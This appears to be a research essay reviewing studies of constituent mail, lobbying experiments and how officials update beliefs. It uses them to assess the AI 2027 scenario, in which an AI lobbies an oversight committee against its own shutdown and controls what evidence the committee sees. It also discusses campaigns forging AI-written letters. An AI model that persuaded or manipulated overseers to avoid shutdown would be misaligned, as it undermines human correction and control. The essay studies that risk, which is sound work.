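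But legislators' staff have much more reason to suspect that a letter was written by AI now than in 2020, when they had little. One British MP's caseworker says that half of her office's emails involve AI, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Repeating the experiment today would probably involve better letters and warier readers, and it is hard to guess which change would matter more.

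Nobody appears to have replicated Kreps and Kriner's field experiment, in the United States or elsewhere. The British experiment, *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, examined how MPs treat constituents who agree or disagree with them, and did not involve AI. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out a plan to build on Kreps and Kriner's work with members of the public as participants. They wanted to find out whether people who know that AI can write emails to politicians still think it worthwhile to contact one.

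### Whether contact from constituents changes votes

An AI letter that passes as genuine is useful to a campaign only if genuine letters have some effect. Three field experiments with state legislators, none of which used AI, suggest that contact from constituents, or information about constituents' views, can change how legislators vote.

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published the earliest of these experiments in 2009. Volunteers emailed randomly selected New Hampshire legislators in support of an upcoming bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the legislators received about three messages each, and the campaign raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan called the effect "substantial" in his conclusion, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints.

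The post also reports that the result was statistically significant, but that would be true even if the confidence interval ran from just above 0 to almost 40 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the emails had some effect than that the effect was as large as 20 points.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested whether phone calls from constituents changed how Michigan legislators voted. In 2011 a coalition was campaigning for a law requiring public schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or to a comparison group that got none. The legislators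 assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

Before the random assignment, Bergan and Cole sorted the legislators by party, chamber, earlier votes on bullying and several other characteristics, so that the groups would be similar despite their small size. The small groups still leave a lot of uncertainty. If Michigan's 148 legislators were divided into four equal groups, the comparison group had 37 members, and one vote changed its level of support by almost 3 percentage points. If 80% of that group supported the bill, a simple comparison would put the effect of the calls anywhere between about −2 and 26 points. Sorting the legislators and adjusting for their voting records would narrow this range, but probably not enough to rule out an effect of 3 points or one of 20.

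The number of calls made no detectable difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) suggests that a few calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues. The obvious advantage of a language model is that it can write many letters, but if 65 calls achieve no more than 22, a campaign gains little by sending thousands of letters to one legislator. It might gain more by sending a few letters to every legislator about every minor bill, which was previously too much work. However, the comparison between call targets is even less precise than the main result. Each group had only a few dozen members, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from extra calls.

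Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether information about public opinion, without an accompanying campaign, affects how legislators vote. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. Then they gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

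New Mexico's legislature has 112 seats, so neither group can have had more than 56 members. With groups that small, even a simple comparison of the share who voted yes has a margin of error of nearly 19 percentage points either way, so only a large effect would be detectable. Legislators who received the survey results may also have passed them on to some of the comparison group, in which case the difference between the groups would understate the full effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes to allow for this and estimated that the full effect was nearly twice as large. In a correction, Coppock (2016) reported a coding error that made the published results wrong, so the larger estimate is unsafe to use.

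All three estimates are well above the average effect of campaign contact on American voters' choice of candidate, which Kalla and Broockman found to be zero. The difference is less surprising given that the Michigan bill got little media coverage, the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and legislators had few other signs of what voters wanted. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues. Whether to shut down a powerful AI system would be such an issue amid the public fury that AI 2027 describes.

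Results like these also don't extend to every attempt to influence a legislator. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. Constituents may have an advantage over lobbyists because they can vote the legislator out.

### How congressional staff weigh mail

Congress receives much more mail than state legislatures, and surveys of staff give some idea of which messages get through. In written testimony, Neblo (2025) estimated that about one in seven American adults contacts a member of Congress each year. In a House district with around 600,000 adults, that is roughly 85,000 people. A handful of calls that might stand out in a state legislature would hardly be noticed in Congress.

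The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, has asked staff how much influence different kinds of contact might have on a member who has not yet made a firm decision. According to Roll Call's *Report Shows 'Untapped Power' of Constituent Advocacy* (2017), the foundation ran nine surveys of staff between 2004 and 2016, and four of citizens who lobby Congress, with over 1,200 responses in total. Campaign groups often repeat the results. RESULTS's *We're Doing It Right!* cites a foundation poll of over 250 staff, and ModernAction's *Answer what matters* gives a figure for form letters but doesn't make clear which survey it came from.

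| Type of contact | Staff who expect some or a lot of influence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Visit in person by constituents | 94% | Congressional Management Foundation |
| Individualised email | 92% | Congressional Management Foundation |
| Individualised letter | 90% | RESULTS |
| Letter to the editor of a newspaper | 80% | RESULTS |
| Form letter | 56% | ModernAction |

These figures probably overstate the influence of constituents. "Some influence" could mean very little, and staff who work for an elected politician have a reason to say that voters matter. In a training presentation, the Congressional Management Foundation apparently ranks 15 tactics by influence, and it places a visit from a lobbyist below a phone call. Staff may believe this, but they would also want the public to believe it.

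The ranking of different kinds of mail is more trustworthy than the percentages, because staff have less reason to distort it. The gap between form letters and individualised ones is large, and a language model can close it. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, which helps Congress with new technology, told The Hill that most emails to Congress already come from mass campaigns in which people click a button to send a prepared text (*Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, 2023). With AI, the same campaign could send a different letter for every supporter at almost no extra cost, and staff would have trouble recognising that the letters came from one campaign.

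However, good writing does not make up for living outside the district. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* reports that most interviewees found form letters annoying, though some said their offices tallied them like any others. A form email from a constituent took priority over a personal message from anyone else. The legislators in Kreps and Kriner's experiment also looked first for evidence that the sender lived in the district. A campaign that forges letters therefore needs believable local identities more than good writing.

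### An imitation of public opinion

AI-written letters fall between mass persuasion and the persuasion of decision-makers. They go to a few people with authority, but they work only partly through their arguments. A legislator who votes for an anti-bullying bill after 20 calls may have learned nothing new about bullying, but did learn that some voters cared enough to call. Butler and Nickerson's result is the clearest evidence that legislators respond to information about voters' views, since the researchers gave them survey figures and no argument. Someone who forges letters exploits this responsiveness by giving legislators false information about what voters want.

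The forgery works only while offices treat mail as a sign of public opinion. Letters used to take time to write, so each one showed that somebody cared, and a large pile showed that many people did. Email made the volume of mail a weaker sign of public concern well before language models existed. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that ten thousand emails now cost about as much to produce as one hundred, and that offices flooded with duplicates have had to find new ways to interpret them. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* likewise describes identical form emails as losing their effect.

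Individual letters kept their value because they still took effort. In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe argues that AI has removed this sign of effort as well. He writes that two years earlier, a representative could respect the work a constituent had put into a rebuttal even while disagreeing with it, but now anyone with a cheap AI subscription can produce a polished 2,500-word reply to every article or committee statement.

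Forged letters can quickly make a tally of constituents' mail useless. Suppose 100 constituents write about a bill, 60 in favour and 40 against. A campaign then adds 100 forged letters in favour, which raises support in the tally from 60% to 80%. An office that takes the mail at face value will be badly misled. An office that suspects forgery but can't tell which letters are false, or which side sent them, can't correct the figure and may stop relying on it. If it does, the campaign gains nothing by sending more letters, and the 100 real constituents lose some of their influence too.

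Mail was never a fair sample of public opinion. Broockman and Ryan found that citizens prefer to contact legislators of their own party, so a legislator's mail tends to exaggerate how many people agree with him. Kriner expects offices that lose confidence in mail to rely more on district polls and town meetings, and Kreps also suggests phone calls. One British MP's office has already stopped answering automated "write to your MP" campaigns, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*.

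It is unclear how far American legislators have gone in this direction. In 2023 Kreps told The Hill that she knew of no case of a malicious actor sending fake constituent emails, so offices at that time would have been responding more to the possibility of such emails than to experience with them.

Forged letters lose value as more of them arrive, whereas an AI adviser like the one in AI 2027 can gain trust with use.

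## Lobbying: who gets a meeting and whether it changes decisions

Lobbyists are paid to influence officials, mainly through meetings, calls and briefing papers. Companies, unions and interest groups spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbying Congress, according to Camp and colleagues. AI 2027 says its story would work even if its AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, so it matters how much typical lobbyists achieve. They have to get time with the officials who make a decision, and then change what those officials do. Apart from Kreps and Kriner's work with AI-written letters, nobody appears to have published a field experiment in which AI did the lobbying, so the evidence on both steps comes from lobbying by humans.

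### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a left-wing American campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its supporters. The group wanted the representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen of the group's members in each district, all of them political donors, agreed to attend.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned these requests into an experiment. Each email asked for 30 minutes with the representative or, failing that, a senior aide. The emails were identical except that those sent to 64 randomly chosen offices described the visitors as local campaign donors, while those sent to the other 127 described them as local constituents.

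| Who met the visitors | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The representative or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and chance could easily explain that difference. But they were more likely to meet someone senior. Twelve of the 64 offices that expected donors sent the representative or a senior aide, compared with seven of the 127 that expected constituents. The gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 3 to 24, so the experiment shows that donors had an advantage but not precisely how large it was. Representatives themselves came to meetings at five of the offices that expected donors and three of those that expected constituents,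 which is too few to be confident about a difference.

Both versions of the email made the same case for the bill, so the difference came from who the visitors were. Kalla and Broockman couldn't tell why donors mattered. Offices may have hoped for contributions, although the emails never said the visitors had given to that representative. They may also have expected donors to know or care more about the subject.

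The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the meetings helped. The bill never came to a vote, and only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Several of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting.

Access is still worth having, because a lobbyist who gets no time with an official can't make an argument. Officials' time is limited, so meeting with one group leaves less for others. Skill at persuasion does little to help an outsider, human or AI, get a meeting.

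### Whether a briefing changes a legislator's position

Camp and colleagues tested what happens once lobbyists reach legislators. Between 2016 and 2018, they worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the Northeast. One lobbyist was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and was not highly paid for it. Another worked for a private college, and the third was president of an association of colleges and universities. All three already had good relationships in the legislature.

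The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about bills or budget items, such as what a programme cost and whom it helped. Camp and colleagues then compared these legislators' public support for the measures with that of legislators who had not received the information.

| Experiment | Contact | Sign of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | Meeting in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
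| College lobbyist, 2016 | Emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Emails and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Association president, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Support was no higher with the information in any of the four experiments. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the veterans' advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 3, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of access does not explain the result.

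The 2018 experiment is less informative because none of the 196 legislators tweeted the requested hashtag, whether or not the association president had emailed them. Some may have agreed with the president but not bothered to tweet.

Adam Zelizer, one of Camp's co-authors, had tested briefings in the same Southern legislature a year before the advocate did, and found that they worked. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that research briefings made legislators about 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill. His doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), describes the method. As an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs, Zelizer briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 veterans' bills. He explained what problem each bill addressed, how it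 would change the law and what it would cost, and told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. Adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the gain was 5.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.4.

### Why one briefing worked and the others did not

Legislators may trust a staffer more than a lobbyist. Camp and colleagues tested this directly in their first experiment, in which a Veterans Caucus staffer and the advocate gave the same information in person to different, randomly chosen legislators. Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills that the staffer briefed them on, and Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists.

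That conclusion is less certain than the raw figures suggest. Two bills that were popular anyway happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduced the staffer's effect from about 10 points to 4.0, with an interval from roughly −2 to 10. The staffer's lead over the advocate was about 5 points, and its interval also includes zero.

Zelizer's briefings from the previous year strengthen the case. Their effect of 5.0 points is 6.2 points above the advocate's, with an interval of about 1 to 11.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But the comparison is between different years and bills, and random assignment can't rule out other differences between them. Staff's greater credibility is the most likely explanation, though nobody has firmly established it.

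Zelizer also had little competition. The state had 579 registered lobbyists working for 737 groups, and none of them represented veterans. The legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier, after which members cosponsored fewer veterans' bills. A briefing may have given legislators information that nobody else would have provided. In the Northeastern state, by contrast, dozens of colleges met legislators at an "Advocacy Day" around the time of the 2018 experiment, so one more email can't have added much. But competition doesn't explain why the advocate failed, since he lobbied on veterans' bills in the same legislature as Zelizer and faced no rival lobbying either.

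The measures of support may explain some of the difference, since cosponsoring is a normal part of a legislator's work and tweeting about a line in the budget is not. Still, Camp and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying aides raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner. Lobbying in the capitol building had no effect. If that result holds up, the setting and the relationship mattered more than the information.

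Timing could matter too. The lobbyists arrived when others had already written most of the bills, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when a few people decide what goes into a bill and whether it moves forward. The experiments also excluded some of those people. The college lobbyist's experiments excluded a handful of party leaders because he was unwilling to leave contact with them to chance, and the 2018 experiment excluded party leaders and the heads of important committees. The experiments therefore measure how well lobbyists win over ordinary members in large numbers, but provide little evidence about the few legislators the lobbyists considered indispensable, who are the closest equivalent to the members of a small oversight committee.

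The one attempt to measure repeated lobbying uses the college lobbyist's two experiments. Most legislators took part in both, so some received his information in both years, some in one and some in neither. Those briefed twice supported the measure 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those never briefed. Each group had only 85 observations, so the difference is one supportive tweet versus two. This doesn't suggest that repeated lobbying helps, but the comparison could not have detected a modest benefit, and two rounds of emails a year apart are a poor proxy for an adviser's daily contact.

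### Who responds to information

Zelizer's briefings mainly influenced legislators who were already inclined to agree. He measured this inclination by how often each legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. The briefings made almost no difference among legislators with a low rate. They roughly doubled cosponsorship among those with an average rate, from 5.1% to 10.7%, and had a larger effect at higher rates.

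The pattern is weaker when Zelizer uses scores from the previous session, which the briefings could not have influenced. That analysis covers only returning legislators, and its interval includes zero. All 16 bills were meant to help veterans, a cause few people openly oppose, so the results compare legislators who were keen on a sponsor's bills with those who were indifferent. They can't show how a determined opponent would have reacted.

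The briefings could also reduce support. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Members who had not heard that briefing voted for the bill 93% of the time. Those who had heard it were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing how events unfolded, and the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about −34 to 1 points. The result is a hint that bad news from a trusted source can greatly reduce support for a proposal.

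Persuading one legislator can influence others. Some legislators in the Southern state shared offices, and Zelizer compared those whose officemate had received a briefing with those whose officemate had not. A briefing was nearly 80% as effective on the officemate as on the person who received it. This effect appeared for bills that reached a vote of the full chamber but not for bills that died in committee, which suggests that legislators looked to their colleagues when they had to decide. In an article for the London School of Economics, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer argues that researchers should treat legislators' decisions as dependent on one another.

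### What clients pay lobbyists for

Experiments of this kind are small and rare, so most research on lobbying uses official records. American lobbying firms have to report who their clients are, how much each client paid and which lobbyists did the work. These records show what clients think is worth paying for.

Many lobbyists once worked for politicians. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, examined what happened to those who had worked for a senator when that senator left office. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, immediately and lastingly, and the loss was larger when the senator was more senior. In an earlier version of the study, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the fall at about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. (They credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract that he or she worked on, so this is not the same as lost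 pay.)

The study follows the same lobbyists over time. A lobbyist's knowledge of health policy and skill at explaining it don't change overnight when a senator retires, so a sudden fall in revenue must come mostly from losing the connection. The study compares these lobbyists with others connected to politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed in office, which accounts for changes in the party's general fortunes. However, the estimate for senators is based on only 88 affected lobbyists, and the estimate for members of the House was smaller and not clearly different from zero.

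Even so, revenue measures only what clients were willing to pay, not whether the senator ever decided anything differently because of the lobbyist. Clients might have been paying for a meeting, for the senator's trust in a former aide, or for the aide's knowledge of how the senator thinks. They might also have overestimated what any of these could achieve.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared the value of lobbyists' connections with that of their expertise. It used records on about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. It counted lobbyists as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues, and as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaigns.

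One study found that lobbyists follow politicians from subject to subject. If a legislator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator become more likely to work on defence. This is hard to explain if lobbyists mainly sell expertise. But expertise also matters. Politicians mostly keep up relationships with lobbyists from their own party, but their contacts from the opposing party are more likely to be experts. Politicians seem willing to cross party lines to hear from someone who knows the subject.

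Clients pay lobbyists extra for both connections and expertise, but more consistently for connections. Lobbyists tied to a party earn more when that party is in power, but specialists don't earn more when Congress takes up their subject, because non-specialists begin lobbying on it too. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that connections are scarcer than expertise.

Both measures are indirect. Nobody recorded the conversations between lobbyists and politicians, and a donation could reflect friendship, shared beliefs or an attempt to buy attention. Working on few issues is only a rough sign of expertise. At most, the records support the conclusion that clients value a lobbyist's relationship with a politician separately from the lobbyist's knowledge, and usually pay more for the relationship.

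Language models make knowledge much easier to acquire. But if non-specialists could already learn a subject well enough to compete with specialists, greater knowledge alone gives an AI less of an advantage over human lobbyists than it seems. The AI would gain more from a close, trusted relationship with the official.

### Why existing policy usually survives

Few studies connect lobbying with what happens to a bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) says this is partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each bill. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out that legislators also hear from staff, constituents, colleagues and the media, so it is hard to attribute a vote to any one source. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists lobbying's effect on policy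 choices among the field's main unresolved problems.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed policy disputes in Washington over several years and found that the existing policy usually survived.

A lobbyist who wants nothing to change has a much easier job than one who wants a new law, partly because a bill has to get through several stages and its opponents need to stop it at only one. If a bill had a 70% chance of getting through each of four stages, such as a committee, two chambers and the President, it would become law only 24% of the time.

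The finding doesn't show that the defenders' lobbying preserved the policy. The recorded outcomes would look the same if the two sides had cancelled each other out, or if the stages a proposal must pass would have stopped most proposals without any lobbying.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law very little, yet was highly profitable for the companies that paid for it.

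To see how both can be true, suppose a tax break is worth $500 million to an industry, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. The lobbying is then worth $2.5 million on average. Spending $1 million on it would be a good investment, even though it would make no difference 199 times out of 200.

Kang's estimate depends on assumptions about how companies choose what to lobby for. They might spend most on policies that are likely to pass anyway, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is, or on policies that are likely to fail, which would make it look less effective. Kang couldn't distinguish these cases by observation alone, so the estimate needed a model of the companies' decisions.

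Kang's result suggests that lobbying can bring high returns even if lobbyists don't control policy. A company can profit from many small improvements in its odds because it loses little when most of them don't change the outcome. But if a single vote could shut down an AI, raising its chance of winning that vote from 60% to 60.5% would leave it almost as likely to lose as before.

### Helping legislators who already agree

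Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks wasteful if their job is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mostly do work and provide information for these legislators, so that the legislators can do more for a cause they already support.

During the 2009 debate on health-care reform, for example, more than a dozen House members put statements into the official record that lobbyists for Genentech, a large biotechnology company, had written in whole or in part, according to a press report that Bertrand and colleagues quote.

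Suppose one of these members already liked the provision the company wanted, but had a small staff and dozens of other issues to follow. Without help, she would have voted for the provision and said nothing. If lobbyists give her a finished text, she makes a statement, and her colleagues learn that the provision has a defender. By doing some of the work for her, the lobbyists get her to do more for the provision without changing her opinion of it.

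One older theory treats lobbying as an exchange, in which the company offers the member something she wants, such as campaign money, for a vote she would not otherwise have cast. Another treats it as persuasion, in which the company gives her evidence to change her mind. Both theories imply that lobbyists should concentrate on members who are undecided or opposed, since supporters' votes are already safe, whereas the subsidy theory implies that they should concentrate on supporters who are short of time.

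The evidence on whom lobbyists approach fits the subsidy theory fairly well. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) examines four policy areas, including health care and trade, and finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. It also estimates that lobbying modestly affects votes, moving legislators towards the opinions of their own districts. But the study uses campaign contributions as a substitute for records of lobbying contacts, and groups might produce much the same data by donating to friendly legislators just to keep them in office.

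Zelizer's results also fit the theory, since his briefings worked best on legislators who already tended to support a sponsor's bills. Camp and colleagues' finding that lobbying had no effect is harder to reconcile with it. A one-page summary of a budget programme is a form of help, and a busy supporter might tweet or cosponsor more readily after receiving one, so the study tested more than whether lobbying changes minds. Its results suggest at least that a small amount of help, offered late in the process, achieves very little.

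Language models draft speeches, summaries and amendments quickly and cheaply, so a lobbying firm with AI could supply many more legislators, including those who were never worth the effort before. But a ready-made speech is valuable because the legislator's own staff lack time to write one, and if they also use AI, they need the lobbyist's draft less. The advantage would then pass to whoever controls the staff's AI.

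### Whether ordinary lobbying skill would be enough

In AI 2027, Agent-5 mostly has to defend a decision the committee has already made. Lobbying research suggests that lobbyists do best when they have access, help people who already lean their way, and defend an existing policy. Agent-5 can do all three in the scenario, so its task looks achievable for a persuader of ordinary skill.

CREDO Action's supporters asked for half-hour meetings and usually didn't get to see anyone senior. Agent-5 reaches officials the way a new aide does, without having to ask for a meeting.

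That makes Zelizer, who worked inside the legislature, a better comparison than the college lobbyist who sent emails. If legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, an AI that officials regard as their own adviser could be more persuasive than an equally skilled lobbyist. But officials who remembered which company built the AI, and what that company wanted, might treat its advice as cautiously as they treat a lobbyist's.

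Defending an existing policy probably gives Agent-5 less of an advantage than it gives a company fighting a bill. The company has several chances to stop the bill, including in a second chamber, while the committee could shut down Agent-5 with one vote.

Ordinary skill looks much less adequate if the committee has decided against the AI, as in the story's other ending, because the AI would then need to win over members who had just voted to stop using it. None of the lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments produced a detectable gain, even on uncontroversial measures, and Zelizer's briefings had almost no effect on legislators who were not already inclined to agree. Phone calls did win votes in *Call Your Legislator*, but the callers were constituents.

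A small committee might be easier to move than these results suggest, since one convert can sway others, as the officemates did. In a committee split 6–4, that could help either side. A researcher who convinced one wavering member that the system was dangerous might gain a second vote without speaking to anyone else.

This evidence applies only roughly to other decision-makers. The experiments all involved legislators, but *Informational Lobbying*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that lobbying also targets regulators and other executive officials. The positions the experiments measured also carried little risk for the legislators. A company executive deciding whether to shut down his firm's most valuable system has far more at stake than a state legislator deciding whether to cosponsor a veterans' bill, and probably has firmer views about the decision.

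An ordinary lobbyist also cannot stop opponents from briefing the same officials. Zelizer's faulty bill suggests how much damage a single critical briefing can do, even to a proposal that almost everyone supported. In the story, Agent-5 avoids this because its position inside the company lets it control which evidence the committee sees. Lobbying skill alone would not give it that control.

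## How officials, executives and experts revise their beliefs

Research on lobbying mostly records what legislators do, such as cosponsoring a bill, and rarely shows whether their beliefs changed first. Other researchers have measured beliefs by asking officials for their views before and after showing them evidence about a policy. These experiments help show whether expertise and responsibility make people harder to persuade. In the British chatbot experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, a hint that knowledge may make people harder to persuade.

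### How the same evidence moves two people differently

Suppose an expert and a newcomer both expect that paying poor families to send their children to school would raise enrolment by 2 percentage points. The expert has studied such programmes for years and is fairly sure of her estimate, while the newcomer is guessing. A new study then reports a gain of 6 points.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how far each of them should move. It makes the new belief a weighted average of the old belief, called the prior, and the evidence:

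new belief = old belief + k × (evidence − old belief)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of evidence)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures uncertainty. The weight k runs from 0 (ignoring the study) to 1 (accepting its result outright).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the expert's estimate, 4 points for the newcomer's and 2 points for the study's. The expert's k is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so her estimate rises from 2 to 2.8. The newcomer's k is 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, so his rises from 2 to 5.2. The expert's estimate changes less because she has already seen a lot of evidence and one more study adds little to it, not because she is stubborn.

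Bringing the expert to 5.2 would take 16 independent studies, all with the same result and precision. Describing one study in 16 ways should not move her further than describing it once. A persuader who relies on making many claims therefore has less to gain from an expert, unless the claims rest on evidence that is new to her.

Distrust of the source works like extra uncertainty about the evidence. If both people suspect that the sponsor wanted a good result, they might treat the study's standard deviation as 4 points instead of 2. The newcomer's estimate then moves only to 4.0, and the expert's to about 2.2.

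A decision usually depends on whether a belief crosses some threshold. If both would fund the programme only if they expected a gain of at least 3 points, the study persuades the newcomer but not the expert, whose estimate rises only to 2.8. If she had started at 2.5, the same study would have raised her estimate to 3.2 and changed her decision. Confident people change their beliefs only a little, but that can be enough to change a decision if they started near the threshold.

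### How far officials move

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) used this formula to judge how officials respond to evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance projects in developing countries. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. More senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like these.

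Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme, saw the results of two imaginary studies, and then assigned probabilities again. The answers showed both what people expected and how sure they were, so Vivalt and Coville could calculate how much each person should have revised their beliefs.

Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they were less familiar with the programmes. These officials seem to have been confident despite knowing the evidence less well than the expert in the example, who was confident because she knew it.

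Participants who were very familiar with the relevant studies typically changed their beliefs less, as the formula predicts. Researchers and aid staff also tended to change their beliefs less than a comparison group of online workers, while policymakers changed theirs about as much as the online workers. The comparison is imprecise because it included only about 85 policymakers, but it gives no sign that working in government made people resistant to evidence.

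The answers were also very noisy. Only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1. The rest came from participants who moved away from the evidence or overshot it, perhaps partly because they had trouble with the on-screen sliders.

Participants gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. On the 0-to-1 scale the difference was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.29. When Vivalt and Coville left out every answer outside the scale, the difference fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

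*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a larger experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, found no bias towards good news. Such a bias would make Agent-5's reassuring reports in AI 2027 more effective. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy, so they resemble the decision-makers in a takeover scenario more than ordinary legislators do.

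The officials predicted how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Hjort and colleagues then showed them the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. About a quarter did not move, although the answer options were too coarse to record a slight change. Officials gave good and bad news almost the same weight and did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

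Officials also wanted the information. They could trade tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn a study's result, and the researchers estimated that they gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. Because the experiment had given them the tickets, they may have spent them more freely than they would have spent their salaries.

Both experiments suggest that officials pay too little attention to how reliable a result is. Under the formula, a study's weight relative to the prior's should grow in proportion to the study's sample size. The Colombian trial was nearly 11 times as large as one of the Jamaican trials, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much relative weight. Hjort and colleagues call this calculation suggestive, and it can't show whether officials underweighted the large study or overweighted the small one. Vivalt and Coville's evidence for the same tendency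 is weaker and depends on which answers they include.

If the tendency is real, early evidence gets too much weight compared with later evidence. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who sees six studies of one programme. His estimate of the effect would be only slightly too high, at 4.5 points instead of the 4.1 given by the formula. But he would be far too sure of it, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Someone who is that sure after a few studies will give less weight to the next one, even if it is much better. The first adviser to brief an official could therefore make it harder for later advisers to change the official's mind.

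### Evidence on a contested question

Few people have political reasons to deny that a programme for young children works. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when officials do have such reasons. They tested 954 Danish city councillors on whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services, a question that divides them.

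The councillors first stated their views on that question. Later in the survey, they saw a table of made-up figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. At the first school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but a reader has to compare proportions to see this because the first has more satisfied parents. Other councillors saw similar figures on road maintenance.

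When the suppliers were called A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors identified the better one, and their political views made no clear difference. Other councillors saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled public and private. The table below gives the estimated share of correct answers among councillors at the two ends of the range of political views.

| Better supplier in the figures | Councillors whose views the figures supported | Councillors whose views the figures contradicted |
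|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 92% | 42% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road service | 84% | 61% |

With only two possible answers, random guessing would be right half the time, and some of these groups did worse than that. Chance could explain the gap in the last row but probably doesn't explain the others.

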